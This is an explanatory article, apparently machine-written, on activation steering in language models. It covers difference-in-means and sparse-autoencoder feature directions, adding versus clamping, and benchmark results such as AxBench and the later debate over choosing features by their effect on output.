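# Activation Steering: Does Amplifying an Identified Feature Improve Task Performance?

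## How a feature is found and amplified, and what counts as improvement

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. A researcher finds a direction in the activations that seems to represent a concept or behaviour, such as weddings, honesty or step-by-step reasoning, and shifts the activations along it. Early work used the technique mostly to change topic, tone and character. Experiments on whether it also helps with tasks that have right answers, such as arithmetic problems or multiple-choice science questions, have reported large gains, no gains and losses.

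A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes at one layer for one token is an activation. Most steering acts on the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If $x_l$ is the stream on its way into layer $l$, then

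$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l),$$

where $F_l$ stands for everything the layer computes, including whatever it brings over from earlier tokens. After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Since each layer adds to the stream and none overwrites it, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 is still there at layer 20, unless some layer in between has written its opposite. The vectors are long: GPT-2-XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters from 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token.

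### Two ways to find a direction

Nearly every steering method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its activations, although some measurements count against it. The further an activation reaches along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) combines this hypothesis with superposition, the idea that a model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. Because the angles are not exact, a push along one direction also moves the activation a little along many others, which is called interference. A feature here means a pattern in the activations that researchers have tied to a concept or behaviour. Researchers amplify a feature along its feature direction, the vector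 that represents it in the activations.

The simpler way to get a direction is to subtract averages. Researchers collect a set of texts $D_+$ that show the concept and a set $D_-$ that do not, run both through the model, record the activation $a(p)$ for each text $p$ at one chosen layer, and compute the difference-in-means vector

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p).$$

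Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built such vectors from hundreds of matched pairs so that incidental differences in wording would average out. The method's weakness is that any consistent difference between the two sets stays in the vector, even if it is unrelated to the concept. If the honest answer were always option (A), the vector would partly encode the letter A, so Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, shuffled the letters before extracting their vectors. Similarly, a vector that contrasts prompts asking for reasoning with prompts asking for a bare answer will also encode length and formatting. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, give this as their reason for preferring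 the alternative.

The alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of features. Nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Its encoder measures how active each feature $i$ is,

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder direction, $b_i$ is a learned offset and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Its decoder then writes the activation back as a weighted sum,

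$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes feature activity, so almost all features are zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features. Across all three, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

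The features in a trained SAE have no labels. Researchers, or another language model, name each feature after examining the texts on which it is most active. The name is a guess based on what the feature responds to. An input feature, which mainly reflects the model's input text, can therefore get the same name as an output feature, which mainly changes the text the model generates next.

Each SAE feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and steering normally uses the decoder's. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain that the encoder detects a concept while the decoder generates it, and that a good detector's weights can reflect more than the signal. For example, suppose that a concept of strength $s$ affects only the first of two numbers, while background noise $n$ affects both, so that $x = (s + n,\; n)$. The best detector is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting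 the second number from the first leaves exactly $s$, but the model writes the concept along $(1, 0)$. Steering with three times the detector adds $(3, -3)$, which lowers the second number by 3 even though the concept doesn't affect that number.

Probes also show that the direction that best detects a feature may not be the best one for steering. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they contain some information. They often score it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe's weights also form a direction that can be used for steering. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared steering directions on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The unsteered model scored 30.5%. Steering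 along the probe's weights, the direction that best separated true answers from false ones, raised the score to 34.8%, while steering along the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers raised it to 42.3%.

### Adding, clamping and suppressing

With a direction in hand, the plainest operation is addition. At the chosen layer the researcher replaces the activation $x$ with

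$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The multiplier $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

Clamping needs an SAE, since it fixes the feature's activation at a set value $c$ whatever it was before. Templeton and colleagues did it as follows. They passed $x$ through the SAE to get all feature activations and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and set aside the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE had failed to capture. They replaced the one activation $f_i(x)$ with $c$, decoded again, and added $e$ back. All the untouched features cancel in this calculation, which leaves

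$$x' = x + \bigl(c - f_i(x)\bigr)\, d_i.$$

Clamping therefore adds a multiple of the decoder direction that depends on the token. The multiple is large where the feature was inactive and small where it was already strongly active.

The error term matters when measuring accuracy because without it the model would continue from the SAE's imperfect copy of the activation. If that copy captures 65% of the variance, about a third is lost before the feature is changed, and any drop in the score would mix the effect of the feature with the damage from copying. He and colleagues use an equivalent safeguard. They decode the features twice, with and without the change, and add only the difference to the original activation. Inside the SAE, they add to the feature's value rather than clamp it. The addition is $\alpha$ times the value's mean absolute size and comes before the encoder's cut-off at zero,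 so it can activate a feature that was inactive.

To suppress a feature, researchers can add a negative multiple of $v$, or clamp the feature to zero or to a negative number. A negative clamp removes the concept and also moves the model's activation backwards along the decoder direction, to a point the SAE cannot represent because its encoder never produces negative feature activations.

An example in three dimensions shows how these operations differ. Suppose one feature has decoder direction $d = (0.6,\, 0.8,\, 0)$, which has length 1, and a second feature has direction $(0,\, 0,\, 1)$. Suppose also that the encoder directions equal the decoder directions and all offsets are zero. Token A has the activation vector $(2,\, 1,\, 3)$. The first feature's activation is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$ and the second's is 3, so the reconstruction is $(1.2,\, 1.6,\, 3)$ and the error is $(0.8,\,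 -0.6,\, 0)$. Token B has the activation vector $(0.8,\, -0.6,\, 1)$. The first feature's activation is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, and the error is the same as for A.

| Operation | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 3), feature at 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 1), feature at 0 |
| Add 6*d* | (5.6, 5.8, 3), feature at 8 | (4.4, 4.2, 1), feature at 6 |
| Clamp to 6 | (4.4, 4.2, 3), feature at 6 | (4.4, 4.2, 1), feature at 6 |
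| Clamp to 6, error dropped | (3.6, 4.8, 3) | (3.6, 4.8, 1) |
| Clamp to 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | (0.8, −0.6, 1), unchanged |
| Add −6*d* | (−1.6, −3.8, 3) | (−2.8, −5.4, 1) |

Adding preserves the difference between the tokens, so A still has 2 more of the feature than B. Clamping erases that difference, so later layers can no longer use this direction to distinguish the token that really had the concept. This hardly matters for topic or tone, but it could matter a lot for a task that depends on locating something, such as finding the line of a calculation that contains the mistake. When suppressing a feature, however, clamping to zero leaves token B unchanged, whereas subtracting alters it even though it has none of the feature to remove.

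### Layer, position and strength

Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer, at which tokens and how strongly. They usually find the layer by trial and error. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, got the best results at layers 6 and 7 of 12 and had little success at the very bottom or top of the network. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, found that a vector about weddings was most effective at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL's 48. Probing is a poor guide to the best layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe read the concept best at layer 27, while steering worked best at layer 20.

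Studies differ in which token positions they steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector near the start of the prompt, Rimsky and colleagues at every position after the prompt, and Templeton and colleagues at every position, while He and colleagues steered only the first token that the model generated. Steering at one position can act as a trigger, whereas steering at every position keeps affecting the model throughout the answer, even where it copies a number or closes a bracket.

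Features differ in how strongly they normally activate, so steering strength needs a scale. If one feature usually reaches an activation of 2 and another 200, adding 20 makes the first eleven times as large and the second only a tenth larger. Researchers therefore measure strength relative to typical activations, but each group uses its own unit. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest activation they saw in the SAE's training data, so if the feature in the three-dimensional example had a maximum of 3, the clamp to 6 would be a strength of 2. Li and colleagues use standard deviations along the direction, and He and colleagues use mean absolute activations. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest activation on the current token, because a fixed value can have drastically different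 effects on different tokens and prompts. Because the units differ, a strength of 10 in one paper is not comparable with a strength of 10 in another. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how far the edited activation is from the original.

Templeton and colleagues typically set features to between −10 and 10 times their maximum values, and found that interesting effects usually required values the features never reached without intervention. They suspect this is because related features are normally active together, so one feature alone has to be unnaturally strong. At around 100 times the maximum, the model repeated a single token. The best value also varied between features, so Jørgensen and Hansen tune it separately for each one.

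### From sentence recovery to Claude 3 Sonnet

The term "steering vector" comes from Subramani and colleagues, who tested whether a frozen model already contains the information needed to produce any given sentence. For each target sentence, they added a random vector to the activations of the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and adjusted it by gradient descent to maximise the probability the model assigned to the sentence. In the middle layers this recovered sentences almost word for word, with scores above 99 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts. Adding a scaled difference between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews turned "the desserts were very bland" into praise, although larger multiples made the model repeat itself. Turner and colleagues later introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. It subtracts the activations for one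 prompt from those for another, for instance "Hate" from "Love", and adds the result while the model reads a new prompt. A wedding vector raised the share of outputs containing wedding words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer, and left answers to factual questions practically unchanged. With steering, LLaMA-3 continued 67% of negative film-review openings in a positive vein, up from 42%. Turner and colleagues did not test effects on reasoning, and they doubted that steering could teach a model a new skill.

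Li and colleagues designed inference-time intervention to produce more correct answers. It works on attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones, and the best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes (48 in their main setting) and, at every generated token, shifted each head's output by $\alpha\sigma\theta$, where $\theta$ is the direction from the false mean to the true mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation along it. On Alpaca, a small instruction-following model from 2023, the main TruthfulQA score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1%. Alpaca is far weaker than today's models, but much later work followed the same approach. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied SAE features to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When they clamped the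 feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. In a small comparison of seven concepts, they could steer with every feature but with only two of the difference vectors built from the same handful of examples, and they noted that more examples might well close the gap. They aimed to show that features have the effects their labels suggest, not to raise test scores.

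### More of a behaviour is not more right answers

Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet show that steering can change a model's behavior as intended without improving its answers. One feature responds to functions that perform addition. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum and asked for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The steering worked, but it made the model get wrong a question it had answered correctly without steering. Similarly, when they clamped a feature for code errors to three times its maximum, the model reported an error in a program that had none. Clamping the same feature to minus five times its maximum once led the model to rewrite a faulty program without the bug. That looks like better performance, but it is a single case, and the researchers found it sensitive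 to the details of the prompt.

Steering success is the share of outputs that show the intended concept or behaviour, and task performance is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Only a rise in task performance counts as improvement here. A truthfulness score alone can mislead, because a model that answers "I have no comment" every time is perfectly truthful. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of true answers by the share of informative ones. On Vicuna, another small model from 2023, steering raised the share of true answers by 33 points, from 55.6% to 88.6%. The combined score rose by 22.5 points, from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. When the model only had to rank given answers by probability, the gain was 5.6 points.

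It is still reasonable to hope for real improvement, because models often fail at things they can do. Turner and colleagues call this unused ability an elicitation overhang and point out that asking a model to think step by step raises its scores without telling it anything about the task. Li and colleagues found a 40% difference between how accurately a probe could tell true answers from false inside LLaMA-7B and how accurately the model itself answered. If the right answer is already in the activations, steering might bring it out. Li and colleagues' vectors also raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 35.7% to 40.2% with no further tuning. This result bears most directly on whether steering improves task performance, and it is encouraging but limited. The model started not far above the 25% expected from guessing, the researchers suspect that the exam's format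 resembles that of TruthfulQA, and they tested neither a better prompt nor a random direction on MMLU.

### The comparisons a claim needs

A claim that amplifying a feature improves performance needs at least five checks. The steered model should be compared with the unsteered model, a good prompt, fine-tuning, and steering along a random direction of equal size, and it should be tested on questions that nobody used to choose the settings. The choice of baseline alone can determine whether steering appears to help. Li and colleagues compared several baselines on LLaMA-7B, giving each method the same 5% of the TruthfulQA questions to learn from. Their few-shot prompt puts some questions with correct answers before the new question.

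| Method | True × informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Few-shot prompt and steering | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Steering scores 13 points higher than the unsteered model, a relative increase of more than 40%, but 6 points lower than the prompt. Adding steering to the prompt gains 1.9 points on open answers and nothing on multiple choice. These results all come from the same experiment, and a paper that reported only the first would make steering look much more effective than the full set does. This risk is greatest on reasoning tasks, where the weak baseline is direct prompting, which asks only for the answer, and the strong one is a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A vector that only gets the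 model to write out its reasoning can score far above direct prompting and still do no better than a one-sentence instruction.

Steering should be compared with fine-tuning because both need training data, and the labelled examples used to build the vector could instead be used to adjust the weights. In the table above, steering scores 7.4 points higher than fine-tuning on open answers, which suggests that a vector can be the better use of the examples when there are few of them.

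The random direction is a control for a different possibility, that any disturbance might have helped, for instance by knocking the model out of a habit of giving short replies. In a separate comparison by Li and colleagues, with both directions applied at a strength of 20, a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the difference in means raised it to 42.3%. This is some evidence that the choice of direction matters, but it is weaker than it seems, because the random direction disturbed the model much less at the same nominal strength. It changed the next-token probabilities by 0.02 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, compared with 0.27 for the difference in means. *SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering, uses a stricter test that holds the functional change fixed when comparing directions.

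Settings should be chosen on one set of questions and scored on another, because the best of many settings can score well by chance. A search over 20 layers and 10 strengths tries 200 settings. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 50% and each setting only changes which questions it gets right. On a test of 100 questions, each setting's score would vary by about 5 points either way, and the best of 200 independent tries would score around 64%. Real settings are not independent of one another, so the inflation is smaller, but it is still due to chance. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) chooses the layers and the strength on validation questions only, over five random splits, and its main effects hold in all three models tested. Li and colleagues likewise computed directions on one half of TruthfulQA and tested them on the other, after choosing the strength and number of heads on a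 tenth of the questions.

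## Adding a concept to text: the AxBench results and the dispute over feature choice

The first question about steering is whether amplifying a feature reliably puts its concept into the text. If steering along a feature labelled "baseball" does not make a model write about baseball, there is little reason to expect that steering along one labelled "reasoning" will make it reason. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows that steering can work, but a few striking cases do not show how often it does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) measured this for hundreds of concepts, and SAE features scored far below a simple prompt. Later studies dispute how much of that result is due to SAEs and how much to the choice of features.

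### What AxBench measures

AxBench pairs each concept with an SAE feature in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. The concepts are the features' labels on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features with descriptions written by language models. For each concept, Wu and colleagues steer the model while it answers ten unrelated requests from Alpaca-Eval, a set of everyday instructions for testing chat assistants. For example, a model steered towards dinosaurs might have to suggest names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school.

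A second language model then gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. The concept rating $C$ measures how clearly and naturally the concept appears, the instruction rating $I$ whether the answer relates to the request, and the fluency rating $F$ whether the text reads well. The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, a little below their ordinary average of 1.33. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, so an excellent answer that never mentions dinosaurs scores zero, and so does one that repeats the word "dinosaur" until it reaches the length limit.

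Steering strength matters a great deal under this rule. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering lowers the instruction rating, so the best strength is a compromise between bringing the concept in and keeping to the request. They chose the strength for each concept on five of its ten instructions and scored the method on the other five. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B:

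| Method | What it does | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Another model writes an instruction to include the concept | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small edit to the activations | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes the model through small added matrices | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains a direction for detecting and steering together | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
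| SAE | Amplifies the feature with the matching label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, chosen by AUROC | Amplifies the feature that best detects the concept | 0.186 | 0.143 |

The prompt scores more than five times as high as the SAE feature at layer 20 and more than seven times as high at layer 31. An average of 0.191 also means that most attempts failed outright. If every successful answer had scored 1.2, only about one in six would have succeeded.

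Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting can seem an unfair comparison, since the model's developers trained it to follow instructions. That objection matters if the aim is to learn whether a feature represents its concept, but much less to someone who just wants the concept in the text, because that person can write a prompt too. The trained methods also have an advantage over the SAE, since they learn from example texts for each concept.

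The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to feature choice. For the last row, Wu and colleagues ignored the catalogue's labels and picked the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. This changed steering scores by no more than 0.005. Among the other methods, too, those that detected concepts better did not steer better. Li and colleagues had found much the same with truthfulness probes.

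### Features that detect a word and features that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, blame the poor AxBench scores on how researchers choose features, because a label based on what activates a feature may not match what the feature makes the model write. They therefore give each feature an input score and an output score, and recommend steering only with features that have high output scores.

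Both scores rely on the logit lens, which takes a vector from inside the model and applies the model's final step directly to it. That step normally turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Arad and colleagues apply the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction to find the tokens that the direction would favour if no later layer altered it. They keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the feature's token list, $L$.

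For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token in each sentence where it peaks. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the score is the fraction of them that also appear in the feature's list:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

A feature that peaks on "primary" and also favours "primary" in the logit lens gets a high input score.

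The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that text. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they compute

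$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The rank term hardly matters in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more, so the multiplier for any such token is at least 0.9996. The unsteered value is also close to zero after a neutral opening. The output score is therefore roughly the probability, under steering, of the most likely token on the feature's list. A single GPU can compute the score in about six seconds.

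The two scores can differ widely. A feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that activates most strongly on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it at low strength has no visible effect on how the model continues "She saw a". At medium strength the model writes about a teacher, and at high strength it writes "school school school". Amplifying the feature has much the same effect as inserting "primary" before the next token, so the model produces what usually follows that word.

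A feature for "hair" at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. The input score is zero because the words that activate the feature most strongly are not the words it promotes. At the right strength, the model continues the same opening by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair is a mess. When the strength is too high, the model again repeats itself, but the repeated word is "hair".

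Features that score high on both measures are rare. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between mostly scored low on both. The few that scored high on both often had odd effects when used for steering. One at layer 18, whose top token is "contact", made the model repeatedly write "lenses", a word that commonly follows "contact".

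The output score works best for concepts with characteristic words. It measures a feature's effect on one token after one opening, and a feature for honesty or careful checking may have no short list of tokens that reveal its effect. A low score is therefore stronger evidence against a "hair" feature than against a feature for a way of thinking. Arad and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit lens is often hard to interpret in early layers, although they found many early features with coherent token lists.

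### How much the filter adds

In their first test, Arad and colleagues steered the two models as they continued 50 neutral openings, and counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of this gain would be expected anyway, because the output score and the count use the same token list. AxBench is a more independent check because a separate model judges whether the concept is present.

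On AxBench, they removed features below several output-score thresholds and averaged the scores of the rest.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as scored by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as scored by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
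| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original AxBench scores. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the filtered scores are 86% higher at layer 20 and 21% higher at layer 31. Three quarters of the layer 31 increase from 0.140 to 0.470 was already present before they removed any features.

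Arad and colleagues attribute the higher starting point to a different sample of instructions or to the instability of using a language model as judge. Their judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas AxBench used a model from OpenAI. They also averaged in a different order, which can make a large difference. AxBench computes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages over answers. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test instructions and then take the harmonic mean. For example, if one answer is rated 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another is rated 0, 2 and 2, both answers score zero and so the AxBench average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither answer combined the concept with the request. On the same ratings, averaging first can never give a lower score than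 the AxBench method.

This weakens the comparison with other methods, whose scores Arad and colleagues take from AxBench. The filtered SAE features' reported score is 91% of LoRA's at layer 20 and higher than ReFT-r1's at layer 31, but a different judge scored those other methods, and their average was stricter. They also had to handle every concept in the benchmark, whereas the SAE average leaves out any concept whose feature the filter removed. A user who wanted one of those concepts would have to find another feature. Even with these advantages, the filtered features score about half as high as the prompt.

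The improvement at layer 20 is still large when the same judge and averaging method are used throughout, so much of the original failure probably came from features that detect a concept without producing it. It is less clear that filtering makes SAEs competitive with fine-tuning.

### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from the tags users give their own questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. A post about a baseball game might carry the tags "baseball" and "mlb". They collected posts from 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and looked for features whose activity matched the tags.

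The matching works as follows. For each post, they compute the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active, and predict that the post has a given tag if the fraction exceeds a threshold. They then compare these predictions with the real tags using a calibrated F1 score,

$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)},$$

where $TP$ counts correct detections, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed posts. The weight $w$ depends on $\pi$, the share of posts with the tag, and adjusts the score as though every tag were equally common, at a rate $\pi_0$. Jørgensen and Hansen set that rate to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $w$ is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss and the score favours features that are rarely active elsewhere.

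Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. For each pair, they clamped the feature at 20 different strengths while Gemma-2-9B answered 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions. They chose the strength with the best overall AxBench score on three quarters of the instructions, scored it on the remaining quarter, and repeated this over many random splits. Wu and colleagues had also tuned the strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one strength for all features and present their own tuning as a change. The more important differences from AxBench are therefore the labels and the selection of features.

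With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering matched AxBench's LoRA scores of 0.602 and 0.580, but prompting still scored higher. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark. On the concept rating alone, steering did almost as well as prompting. Its overall score was lower mainly because it made the answers less fluent and relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research. They also could not steer a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, well with the available SAEs.

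Steering is scored at the best of 20 strengths, chosen using the same rating that Jørgensen and Hansen report, while the prompt gets one attempt. Scoring on unseen instructions prevents lucky answers from inflating the result, but the strength is still optimised for this judge. The extra tuning cannot explain why prompting still won, but it could help steering catch up with LoRA.

They also tuned the labelling method by hand to raise the concept rating, using layer 32 and seven of the forums. Layer 17 and the other four forums were not used for tuning, so they are a fairer test. The overall improvement over the original SAE scores holds at both layers.

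Another weakness of the LoRA comparison is that the two methods steered towards different concepts. The LoRA scores come from the Neuronpedia labels in AxBench, while the new SAE scores come from tags kept after a search for features likely to work. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler tags better. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but they did not train it on them. Their result shows that some SAE features steer much better than the AxBench average, but not that an SAE and LoRA would do equally well on a concept a user chose in advance.

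When Jørgensen and Hansen removed the output score from their selection, performance fell only modestly, even though the output score is central to Arad and colleagues' argument. Features selected without it also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. The two studies may be compatible because they measure detection differently. The input score measures whether a feature peaks on the same words that it promotes, while the tag method checks whether it is active throughout posts on a subject. A feature could be active across a whole discussion of baseball and promote baseball words at every step while peaking on tokens other than the ones it promotes. It would then have a low input score but still be an excellent detector of the topic.

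The language model used as a judge adds some uncertainty. In one example, steering along a feature tagged "ornithology" turned a biography of Walt Disney into the life of a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge gave it a concept rating of 0, which made its total score 0. Jørgensen and Hansen found several such cases. In a small trial, Danish students gave higher scores than the judge on some ratings, but there was no clear evidence that the judge is biased.

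### Does an interpretable feature steer better?

If detecting and producing a concept are separate abilities, an SAE whose features are easy to describe need not be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* by training 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

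The researchers measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature from examples and then predict which unseen texts would activate it. More accurate predictions meant a higher interpretability score. They measured steering with AxBench ratings, using 100 concepts for each SAE. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. This means that in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

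The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and indistinguishable from zero for the densest. One would expect a weak correlation if the distinction between input and output features is sound, because this measure of interpretability depends only on what activates a feature.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by a different criterion, the change in token confidence. They amplified each feature and measured how much the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens rose or fell. Unlike the output score, this criterion measures only how strongly a feature affects the output, not whether the affected tokens relate to the feature's label.

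| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

This supports Arad and colleagues' main point, since selecting features by output score raised steering scores by 70 to 80% on three models, one of them from a different family. The evidence that change in confidence is a better criterion than output score is weaker. Wang and colleagues grouped features by change in confidence, tested the groups for steering, and kept the best group for each SAE, so part of the advantage may come from choosing on the steering score itself. They report an average gain of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply gains of 41%, 37% and 13%.

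They also report that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection, with a correlation of −0.069. However, they correlated interpretability with the percentage by which selection improved each SAE, not with how well the selected features steer. For example, if one SAE improves from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one from 0.20 to 0.40, the second still steers better, but its gain is 100% against the first's 200%. The near-zero correlation therefore shows that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but more interpretable SAEs may still steer better afterwards.

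### Steering with single neurons

Choosing features by their effect on the output does not require an SAE. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. That vector can serve as a steering direction without further training. Interpretability researchers had largely moved away from single neurons because many respond to several unrelated inputs.

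Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested these vectors in open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output, using the passages that activated each neuron most, automated descriptions, and a readout of its output vector in words. The vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, but the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A direction can thus be competitive for steering but weaker as a detector, the opposite of the "primary" feature.

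The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), helps explain why neurons are more usable when judged by their outputs. A neuron may respond to unrelated inputs and still contribute the same thing each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

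This suggests that how researchers choose a steering direction matters at least as much as the tool that produced it. But the neuron study and the AxBench studies use different tests, so their results don't show whether neurons or filtered SAE features work better for steering.

### Why a high score does not mean better answers

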